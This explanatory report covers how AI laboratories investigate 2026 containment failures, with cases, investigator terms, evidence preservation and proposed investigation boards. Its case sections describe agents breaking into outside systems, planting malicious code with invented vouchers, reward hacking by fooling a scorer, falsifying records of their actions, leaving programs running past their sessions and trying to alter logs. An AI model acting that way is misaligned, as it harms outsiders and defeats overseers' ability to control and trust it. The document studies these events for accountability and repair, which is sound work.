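# Investigating containment failures in AI laboratories: causes, responsibility and repair

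## What a containment failure is and what an investigation is for

Containment is the set of technical and procedural limits that an AI laboratory places on what a system can reach or affect during training, testing or internal use. A containment failure occurs when the system reaches or affects something those limits should have kept from it. Several came to light in 2026, when models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and elsewhere reached the public internet and broke into computers whose owners had no part in the tests. The organisations running the tests then had to stop the activity, work out how it had happened, determine who was responsible and decide what to change before starting again.

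### How laboratories test agents

An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a command line or a browser, that takes many steps to complete a task on its own. Laboratories run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI described its sandbox in a technical report on the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Each run gets its own container, a closed-off share of a machine with a shell, the Python language and sometimes a browser. A separate layer controls what the container can contact over the network. Agents that write software need software packages, so OpenAI provided an internal package server, which was meant to remove the need for containers to contact public sites directly. Some workloads could also read web pages through a central cache with its own rules. Others were supposed to have no internet access.

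A sandbox is therefore rarely sealed. Every channel that supplies the agent also connects it to something outside, and OpenAI set its restrictions by weighing security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A common form in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag exercise. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the model is given a fictional scenario, told that a piece of secret information (the "flag") is on another machine, and instructed to break into that machine and retrieve it by any method it can find. Anthropic began cyber evaluations in February 2025 with 40 of these exercises and has added other benchmarks as its models improved.

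Laboratories run these tests with some safeguards off to measure what the model can do. Released models usually sit behind classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous activity. If a model fails a hacking exercise with the filters on, the tester can't easily tell whether the model lacked the skill or the filter stopped it. The laboratory needs to know how skilled the model is because that determines how strong the filters must be at release. According to its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, went further in its July testing and also left internet access on, because a capable human attacker would have it.

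"Safeguards off" can mean several things. The models in Anthropic's incidents ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring for misuse, but they kept their safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that Anthropic sometimes tests. Even so, Anthropic concedes that measuring a model this way "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". With the classifiers off, safety depends mostly on the sandbox and the people who configure it.

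OpenAI says containment should prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, contact with prohibited destinations, and network activity that nobody can trace to a particular run. Preventing these protects outsiders from harm, and it also keeps test results valid. A score on a hacking test doesn't measure hacking ability if the agent fetched the answers from the web. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking, and OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face because it might host solutions to their exercises.

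### Reach is not the same as harm

Whether an event is a containment failure depends on what the system reached, not on whether anyone was harmed. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An event can be both or only one of these. During AISI's testing, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, so this was both a containment failure and a near miss. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. This was only a near miss, because nothing left the sandbox.

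Legal definitions of an AI incident are mostly based on harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires a realised harm such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. California's "critical safety incident" is slightly broader and also covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, the attempt on the software project meets neither definition, because nobody has shown harm and the agent tried to deceive an outsider rather than its developer. An investigator who waited for a legal definition to apply would have missed one of the more instructive events of the year.

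AISI says its case was not a sandbox escape, and in the narrow sense it is right, because the virtual machines held and the internet connection was deliberate. But containment also includes procedural limits, and the agent went beyond the scope of its task, which AISI had not spelled out in its instructions. Google argued that its safety checks had worked because its Gemini model stopped after entering three companies' systems. That is harder to accept, because stopping limited the damage but did not prevent the intrusions.

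### Three different answers to "why"

In an invented example, an engineer sets up a test machine for cyber evaluations and copies a firewall rule from a machine that downloads updates. The rule lets all outbound traffic through. Six weeks later, an agent on the test machine cannot find its fictional target, searches more widely, comes across a real company with the same name and logs in with a guessed password.

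The agent could reach the company because of the firewall rule. That rule is the proximate cause, the fault or act closest to the event.

Why did the agent attack this company, on this day? The fictional target was unreachable, its name matched a real one, and the agent's instructions stated that the machine was offline, so everything it met looked like part of the exercise. These are contributing factors: conditions that made the event more likely or worse without being enough to produce it. With a correct firewall rule, none of them would have let the agent out. (The matching name is not far-fetched. One of Anthropic's incidents involved exactly that.)

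A systemic cause is a feature of procedures, incentives, staffing or oversight that lets proximate causes arise or go uncorrected. The wrong rule may have survived for six weeks because nobody had to read rule changes before they took effect, nobody tested the connection before a run, and managers counted only finished evaluations. Systemic causes can be hard to distinguish from contributing factors, so it helps to ask what would still be there next month. The lack of a connection test would remain and could let another wrong rule go unnoticed, whereas the unlucky name was particular to this event.

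Suppose a laboratory changes 200 firewall rules a year and gets one in a hundred wrong, which leaves an average of two machines open each year. Correcting the rule that the agent used doesn't change that rate. A connection test before each run that catches nine in ten wrong rules reduces it to 0.2 a year, or one every five years.

Finding the systemic cause also takes different evidence. Network logs will show the rule. They won't show who approved it, or whether anyone had worried about it beforehand. Sidhu and colleagues accordingly want organisations to keep records of design decisions, documented safeguards, and approval and escalation pathways alongside the technical record. (Escalation means passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it.)

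### Stopping it, learning from it, judging it

Three jobs follow a containment failure, and organisations often let them run together.

Incident response stops the event. Responders act on suspicion because waiting for certainty does more harm than a false alarm, after which the evaluation can be run again. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. They did not yet know how many runs had gone wrong or why. A response produces a stopped system, warnings to anyone who may be affected, and a log of what the responders did.

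A post-incident review is a structured inquiry into what happened and why, conducted once the event is under control. Investigators look for the explanation that best fits the evidence and state how confident they are in it. They can name several causes and leave some unresolved. They can also recommend an easy repair on modest evidence, since fixing a factor that turns out not to have mattered does little harm. The review produces a timeline, an account of causes and a list of corrective actions, each with an owner, a deadline and a test of whether it works.

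A disciplinary or legal inquiry judges conduct against a rule. In common-law countries, a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court requires that the claim be more likely true than not. Employers tend to use a standard closer to the civil one. The inquiry ends with a sanction, damages, or a finding that the person or company did nothing wrong.

Waiting to understand more of the facts is sensible for a review, but it can delay a warning, as the Australian case shows. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI learnt of this in August and told the government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief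 strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Kwon now says that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

Mixing a review with a judgement also discourages people from speaking candidly. The most useful thing the engineer in the invented example could tell reviewers is something like "I copied the rule because everyone does, and the form doesn't ask when it should expire," because it connects the proximate cause to the systemic one. In a disciplinary interview, the same statement would be a confession. If she thinks the two interviews share a file, she will answer narrowly, perhaps with a lawyer beside her. The reviewers will then conclude that an engineer made a mistake, and the laboratory will retrain her without changing the form.

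In a blameless review, investigators ask why each action made sense at the time and do not punish people who report honestly. Anthropic invoked a "blameless postmortem culture" when it promised to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. A company can misuse blamelessness to make sure nobody ever judges what happened, and the owners of the broken-into systems have reason to object to that. Their concern is a reason to hold a second inquiry, with different people and separate interview notes, rather than to judge people in the blameless review. Many organisations combine the two through a just culture, a policy that treats honest error, risky habit and reckless conduct differently. Both inquiries can use the same logs and settings, because the contents don't depend on who requests them.

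The purposes of an investigation are difficult to keep apart in practice. The Australian government is reviewing the Medicare breach while also considering whether it broke Australian law. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI respond to the Hugging Face intrusion as an expert assisting outside lawyers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* recounts that nearly 100 pages of Australian officials' emails and texts have since gone before parliament. In one of them, a minister's representative gives the good advice to contact the country's AI Safety Institute, but the reason given is that "we will get asked when they were advised".

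### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI have published their own accounts. There is less information about Google and Meta, and most of it comes from the press. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) links both companies to tests by Irregular, the security-testing firm whose environment was also involved in Anthropic's incidents. Irregular notified Google in late July, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report relaying The Guardian. On OpenAI's September case, Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* reports a new escape and an 11-day halt to the company's most advanced training, until 1 October.

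Two of the outside investigators in the table, METR and Redwood Research, are independent organisations that study the behaviour of AI models.

| Incident | Boundary crossed | Who noticed | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face (July) | From an isolated evaluation to the internet, then into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, which disclosed an intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July | OpenAI; outside counsel with CrowdStrike; METR and Redwood Research |
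| Anthropic's models in a partner's evaluations (disclosed 30 July) | From Irregular's test environment, over an internet connection left open by mistake, into three organisations' systems | Anthropic, while reviewing old transcripts | Anthropic and Irregular, with a METR review planned |
| UK AI Security Institute (25 to 28 July) | From the set task to real people and a public software project, over permitted internet access | AISI's security monitoring | AISI, with a METR review planned |
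| Meta (date of the event not reported; disclosed by 19 September) | Outside the bounds of a test linked to Irregular; Meta denies any escape from a secure test space | Not reported; Irregular told the affected laboratories of the problem in late July | ETV Bharat names no investigator |
| Google (May, confirmed in September) | From Irregular's test environment, over mistaken internet access, into three companies' systems | Irregular | Antena 3 names no outside investigator |
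| Australian Medicare portal (June) | From a research task on medical spending into non-public government data | OpenAI, in a retrospective review, by 12 August | OpenAI, Services Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate and a government taskforce, by Information Age's account |
| OpenAI training run (20 September) | Out of the limits around a model in training | Techniques de l'Ingénieur does not say | Techniques de l'Ingénieur does not say |

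Of the organisations in the table that were breached, only Hugging Face is known to have raised the alarm itself. The organisations in Anthropic's three incidents had detected nothing, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach might never have surfaced without OpenAI's email. OpenAI was also slow to recognise its own part in the July incident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

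The disclosures cluster between July and September, but the events go back much further, and several were found only because the Hugging Face case prompted people to recheck their records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, each the record of one agent's run. It reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that this search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. OpenAI was still searching in October, and by then had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

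## Choosing who investigates, with what scope and access

An organisation that discovers a containment failure has to decide, roughly in this order, whether the event deserves a full review, who leads it, which dates and questions it covers, what data and staff the investigators can reach, and who controls what they publish. In 2026 the AI companies mostly made all five decisions themselves. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, notes that the companies control the scope, terms and timing even when they give outsiders access.

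### What should trigger a full review

*The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes three occasions on which OpenAI could have opened a full review before its agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June another team followed up an automated security flag and found more activity linked to the board. On 5 July an outage on the board triggered a security incident. A policy based on what the agent reached would have required a full review in May, while a policy of waiting for proven harm gives no reason to open one on any of these dates.

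Aviation regulators handle a similar problem by listing events that American operators must report to investigators at once, such as an in-flight fire or a failure of the flight controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. A laboratory could write its own list of events that trigger a review, such as an agent entering somebody else's system, an agent gaining administrator rights on the laboratory's infrastructure, or an outsider noticing such activity before the laboratory does. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) records OpenAI's statement that a model first gained administrator access to its package server on 26 June. A rule requiring a review whenever an agent gains administrator rights would have started one fifteen days before the attack.

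There are too few people able to run a large inquiry for each of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI has notified. In most cases a short written review is enough, if people who did not run the test write it and someone outside the evaluation team can order a full inquiry.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) This definition would exclude the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a structured test.

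### Four kinds of investigator

An internal team can start within minutes and see everything. OpenAI's report of 26 August covers the whole episode, from May to the days after the attack, and in it the company concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that the report was almost all text and included neither code nor the prompt that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. Hugging Face's post-mortem, published four weeks earlier, was slightly shorter but included lines of code and evidence from its systems. A breached organisation holds records that the laboratory does not control, so it is a useful check on an internal account.

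Companies that expect lawsuits often have outside lawyers hire the technical specialists, as OpenAI did with CrowdStrike. They do this because of legal privilege, which lets a client refuse to hand over confidential communications with a lawyer made to obtain legal advice. American courts extend this privilege to experts the lawyer needs to understand technical facts. A related doctrine, work product, protects documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation.

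Privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts. Someone suing the laboratory can still demand the firewall logs and question the engineer under oath about what she did. But the plaintiff usually can't get the specialists' memo telling the lawyers which mistakes mattered most, and that memo is the part other laboratories could learn from.

The protection also weakens as more people read the document. After a 2019 breach exposed the data of about 100 million Americans, the bank Capital One had the security firm Mandiant report to its outside lawyers. A federal court still ordered the bank to hand over the report. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. Lawyers conclude that such reports should be kept out of circulation, but this makes it harder to repair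 the system. One solution is to run two inquiries, one for the lawyers and one for the people making the repairs, as the retailer Target did after its 2013 breach.

Privilege also does not protect the engineer who talks, because it belongs to the company, which can later decide to hand her interview to a prosecutor. Careful lawyers warn employees of this before they begin, which makes the interview a poor setting for a blameless review.

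Invited non-profits and state boards avoid some of these problems and bring others. The table compares all four in general terms.

| Arrangement | Independence | Speed | Expertise | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Low; colleagues assess colleagues and the company edits the result | Minutes to hours | Knows the systems, but may share the assumptions that failed | Everything |
| Specialists retained through counsel | Limited; the company is the client and its lawyers control release | Days | Strong on intrusions, often less so on why models behave as they do | Wide but confidential |
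| Invited non-profit | Its own conclusions, on terms the company can refuse | Days to weeks | Strong on model behaviour | What the company agrees to show |
| State board | High, if members have secure terms and a budget | Often a year or more | Broad, but it has to recruit AI specialists | Whatever the law lets it compel |

More than one kind of investigator can examine an incident. OpenAI had an internal team, CrowdStrike and an invited non-profit working on the same one, and no state board existed to join them.

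### The terms of the METR and Redwood inquiry

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the outside inquiry at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They agreed terms on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and started that evening. The plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI extended the total to six by inviting them back on 5 and 6 August, to clarify how it had put the data together, and on 15 and 16 August, when it supplied a much fuller set of transcripts.

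The agreement set seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use, only under test, or never meant for release?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' key actions, in order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
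7. Did the nature of the hacking benchmark contribute to the misbehaviour?

METR had proposed close equivalents of the first six questions in a post the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about the benchmark. That request was reasonable because many of the exercises turned out to be impossible to solve as intended, and impossible tasks lead agents to look for ways to cheat. But all seven questions concern the agents and their test, and none covers what OpenAI's staff knew or why they decided as they did.

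The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded three topics from METR's earlier post: whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and could correct it. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no remit to confirm its claims. They could not study whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. They did not assess whether the cyber classifiers would have stopped the attack, though they thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions.

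OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the package server on the start date, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the end date. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. Nearly all the material came from 7 July or later, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also called *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Both periods left out the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July.

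The investigators could read the logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices, according to a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. Cotra said the team stayed until ten each night. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, and the contents of the main message board. They could request more data but could not fetch it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

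The investigators could not run the main model, which was unreleased and accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a defensible security measure, but it prevented the most direct test of cause, which would have been to put the same model through the same exercise with one condition changed and see whether it still attacked.

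METR took no fee, in keeping with its standing policy, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's API, the interface through which software developers pay to use its models. It estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. The investigators needed the credits because a single transcript could run to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, though it was also the model behind roughly the other 5% of the attacking agents. At their request, OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the last visit.

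OpenAI and the investigators agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of the work, and that OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI limited the published report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and cut some context about how the main model was trained and used. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. In return, the investigators could state on the first page whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They wrote that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

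### How independent was it?

Jackson and Ford object that a company with personal, institutional and financial stakes in the outcome chose the investigators and decided what they saw. Other critics complained that OpenAI took credit for an independent inquiry without submitting to one. An OpenAI spokesperson did call the collaboration "an important precedent for the industry". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told The New York Times that trade secrets don't excuse the limits on the inquiry. She said outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also guard their intellectual property. Even Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thinks the inquiry covered "arguably not even the most important parts". He considers the agents' takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure more revealing than the attack on Hugging Face.

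The investigators disclose all these limits. They respond that bringing researchers in early is very valuable, and that OpenAI was forthcoming once they arrived. In a footnote, they add that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting anyone next time. They say this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

There is little sign that the terms distorted the findings within the seven questions. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that built tools to falsify the records of their own actions, which reflects badly on OpenAI. They also report that the agents went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. This corrects the simpler story that the agents went there to steal answers, which they had already worked out how to produce.

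The damage is that nobody outside OpenAI got to ask certain questions. When Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 9 September, he alleged that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the evaluations continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that the inquiry did not determine when OpenAI became aware, so it can't settle that allegation. That date matters more for assigning responsibility than almost anything the agents wrote to each other.

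So the report is an independent study of how the agents behaved, but OpenAI's critics are right that it isn't an independent investigation of the incident.

The claim that early access has value holds up well. Hawley relied on the inquiry's figures in his own letter, and he would have had far less to use if OpenAI had let nobody in. But the value depended on OpenAI's willingness to allow a third visit. For the first two, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" when they received the fuller set on the third. Had OpenAI held to the original two days, the public would have received a much poorer account under the same label.

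The worry about deterring later invitations is weaker. The investigators told OpenAI in earlier versions of the report that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI responded by inviting them back. This is one case, with senators and reporters watching, and a company under less scrutiny might react differently. But if the worry is justified, it is a reason not to rely on invitations, because readers can't tell which sentences investigators softened in order to be invited again. Cotra herself has said that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies volunteering to be investigated.

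Until someone compels them, companies could at least agree on an investigation's terms before anything goes wrong, when they don't yet know which dates will embarrass them. The terms could let investigators extend the period under review when the evidence leads outside it, and send disputes about redaction to a third party. OpenAI's extra invitations suggest that letting investigators extend the period would not have been hard to accept.

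### The transport board as a model

People who want compulsory investigations usually point to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents in other forms of transport. The president nominates its five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to one party. The board makes no rules and imposes no fines. Its investigators can enter an accident site, take custody of wreckage and flight recorders, copy records and subpoena witnesses. Their inquiry takes priority over those of other federal agencies unless the attorney general concludes that the accident was probably a crime.

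The NTSB is small and can't employ an expert on every engine. Under its party system, it invites organisations with relevant technical knowledge, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to join the investigation. Their specialists work in groups that gather facts under an NTSB investigator. Lawyers, insurers and representatives of people claiming damages can't take part. NTSB staff then write the analysis without the parties, who may submit their own proposed findings. A party that breaks the rules can lose its place, as Tesla did in 2018 after it released information about a fatal crash the board was still investigating.

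Applying this to an AI laboratory would keep most of what worked at OpenAI. The company's engineers would still explain the package server and assemble the transcripts, because nobody else could do it as quickly. The board would decide the dates, the questions and the text.

Congress has also barred anyone from using any part of a board report in a civil action for damages over the accident. Courts do admit the factual reports that individual investigators write, and NTSB employees can testify about facts, though not about the board's conclusions. Like legal privilege, this rule makes candour less risky, but it doesn't let the company keep the analysis to itself. The public can read the board's analysis, while plaintiffs have to prove their case from the underlying evidence.

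The board's report on the collision of an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, shows what such powers can achieve. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* that the board traced the accident to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the government's own regulator. The FAA had let helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from aeroplanes, and it had failed to act on recommendations to move them. An inquiry confined to what the two crews did in the final minutes would have missed this, and the inquiry at OpenAI was confined in roughly the same way.

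However, the NTSB can't make anyone follow its advice. Since 2008 it has recommended equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are, but WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026) reports that the equipment was still not standard. Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026) reports that the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators Congress could make the collision recommendations binding by requiring the bodies concerned to adopt them. The Senate passed one bill unanimously, and the House passed a different one by 396 votes to 10. In late July 2026 the two chambers were still negotiating.

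The board is also slow by the standards of AI, taking about a year to determine the cause of the collision. A laboratory may replace its models several times in that period, so a finding about one of them could arrive after everyone had stopped using it. Findings about approval procedures or monitoring would stay useful for longer. An AI board would routinely need to issue urgent recommendations before finishing an inquiry. The NTSB can do this, and in March 2025, six weeks after the collision, it called for a ban on helicopters using part of the route near the airport when planes were using certain runways.

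### Attempts to build one for computers and AI

The United States has already tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* describes President Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order, which called for review boards on that model. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in 2022. It couldn't subpoena anyone, and its part-time members came from government and the security industry. Even so, it concluded bluntly in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into the email of senior American officials.

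By 2024, senators were asking what the board was for. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a hearing on its "expectations, outcomes, and enduring questions". In January 2025, the incoming Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone networks. The board was based on an executive order, so its members had no statutory terms of office to protect them.

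Two 2026 bills would create an investigation board by law. Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, dated 24 September, closely follows the NTSB model. The board would have subpoena power and five Senate-confirmed members serving five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. Johnson reports that it would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts, and would also study near misses. It would have to publish its findings. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a voluntary, anonymised system through which organisations and individuals could report near misses.

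Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. It would place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects federal networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the bill would set rules on conflicts of interest and access to information, and would require a majority vote of the board to open a review. A board inside an existing agency is easier to set up than a new agency, but it is awkwardly placed if the agency's own conduct comes into question, as the FAA's did.

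A third proposal, a July draft from Sen. Warner's office (2026), would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board under the Department of Commerce to "address artificial intelligence risks", a much less specific task than finding out why a particular event happened.

Markey's board might not have investigated the Hugging Face attack. It would concentrate on incidents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and a commercial site that hosts AI models is not clearly either. The Australian Medicare portal might also fall outside that focus, because it belonged to a foreign government. A bill written in response to these incidents should cover them explicitly, for instance by including any event in which a laboratory's agent enters a system without permission.

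Neither board would assign legal fault, but that is only part of what protects candour at the NTSB. A plaintiff could still read a report that assigns no fault to a jury, so an AI board would also need the NTSB's rule against using board reports in damages suits.

At a House hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, argued against new legislation, saying that a regulation taking two or three years to develop would arrive when the technology looked entirely different (Johnson 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). This is a serious problem for detailed technical standards, but less of one for an investigation board, because the power to demand records and question witnesses doesn't depend on how a model works.

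Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argued that the incidents resulted from human decisions about sandboxes, credentials and objectives, and that existing law can hold operators to a standard of reasonable care. He is right about the decisions, but enforcement alone gives companies more reason to keep their inquiries confidential by running them through lawyers, and it may end in a settlement that leaves the causes largely unexplained. An investigation board and a liability regime serve different purposes, and airlines are subject to both.

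Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a coalition letter in September whose signatories ask the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. They complain that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. The inquiry at OpenAI supports this complaint, but audits before an accident would not by themselves provide investigators afterward.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the party as eager to use its subpoena power. Committees won't need a new law to question AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission had already sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The committees and the FTC can obtain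 the documents that METR never saw.

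## Preserving the evidence and reconstructing events

A subpoena is only useful if the records still exist, and laboratories can destroy them without meaning to. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face began, heavy traffic from agents brought down OpenAI's package server, and on 6 July the company switched to a freshly installed one. According to Wijk and colleagues, this erased the messages that agents had left for each other on the old server. Replacing the server was a sensible repair, but the outside investigators who arrived three weeks later saw only one transcript from before the switch and no copy of the erased messages. They had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps.

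### Stopping the runs and copying the records

Responders have to stop the agents and keep the traces of what they did, but the fastest way to stop an agent often destroys them. Deleting a container also deletes its temporary files and the memory of every program running in it. It is safer to cut the container's outbound connection first, which protects outsiders at once, then freeze the container, copy its memory and disk, and end the run last. If a victim can't wait for the container to be frozen, responders should delete it anyway and record what they lost.

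Programs that an agent started may keep running after the agent's own run ends. Wijk and colleagues found one message that appeared on the agents' board about three and a half hours after the transcript of the agent behind it stops. The agent had left a program running in the background, and that program sent the message. Responders therefore need a list of running programs as well as a list of agents.

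Specialists in computer forensics copy things in order of volatility, starting with whatever will vanish soonest. For an AI agent, the order is roughly:

1. running programs, memory and open network connections
2. temporary files, and transcript entries that the system has not yet saved permanently
3. shared caches and message boards, which other agents can still change
4. logs and staff chats that software deletes on a schedule, until somebody switches the deletion off
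5. disks, code, settings and the model itself

Each copy needs a note of who made it and when, along with a hash, which is a short string calculated from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the hash will no longer match. The copies should be kept in storage that neither the agents nor the people under review can write to.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the day it traced the attack to its own agents. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that ran the board, so they could have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI made its copy. The investigators saw agents try to do this but never saw one succeed. They think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but they can't rule it out. Automatic daily copies to a separate system would have removed most of the doubt, and they would have been made even though nobody at OpenAI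 yet suspected an attack.

### Locking the model away

The model is evidence too, because investigators can put it back in the same situation and see what it does. Anthropic did this after AISI's July incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the model many times from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models tested under similar conditions did so in 0 to 13%. The replays provide good evidence, which no log could have supplied, that the attack was due to something about Mythos 5 and not only to the exercise.

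The percentages depend on where the replay starts. A model restarted one step before an attack is already likely to carry it out, whereas most runs from the beginning might never come near one. The other models also had to continue from a history that Mythos 5 had written.

Nobody could run such a test on the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had encrypted it. OpenAI had reason to be careful, since a model that has broken into another company's servers is dangerous to leave running, and a thief would want its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Because OpenAI encrypted the model instead of deleting it, investigators could still run the test later.

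Investigators can replay the incident without most of what made the model dangerous. They can run one copy on a machine with no outside connection and feed it simulated results when it uses a tool, with two people approving each session. A model that notices the simulation may behave differently, so the test would be imperfect, but still far better than none. A complete ban on replays makes sense for the first few days. To extend it, the laboratory should have to explain why a supervised replay is too risky. The laboratory also has to save the instructions, the tool versions, the run's token budget and the settings that control randomness in the model's output, because the weights alone won't reproduce the run.

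### What each kind of record can show

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Network and access logs | Which machine or account connected to what, and when | Why it connected, or which agent was responsible if many shared a server or a stolen password |
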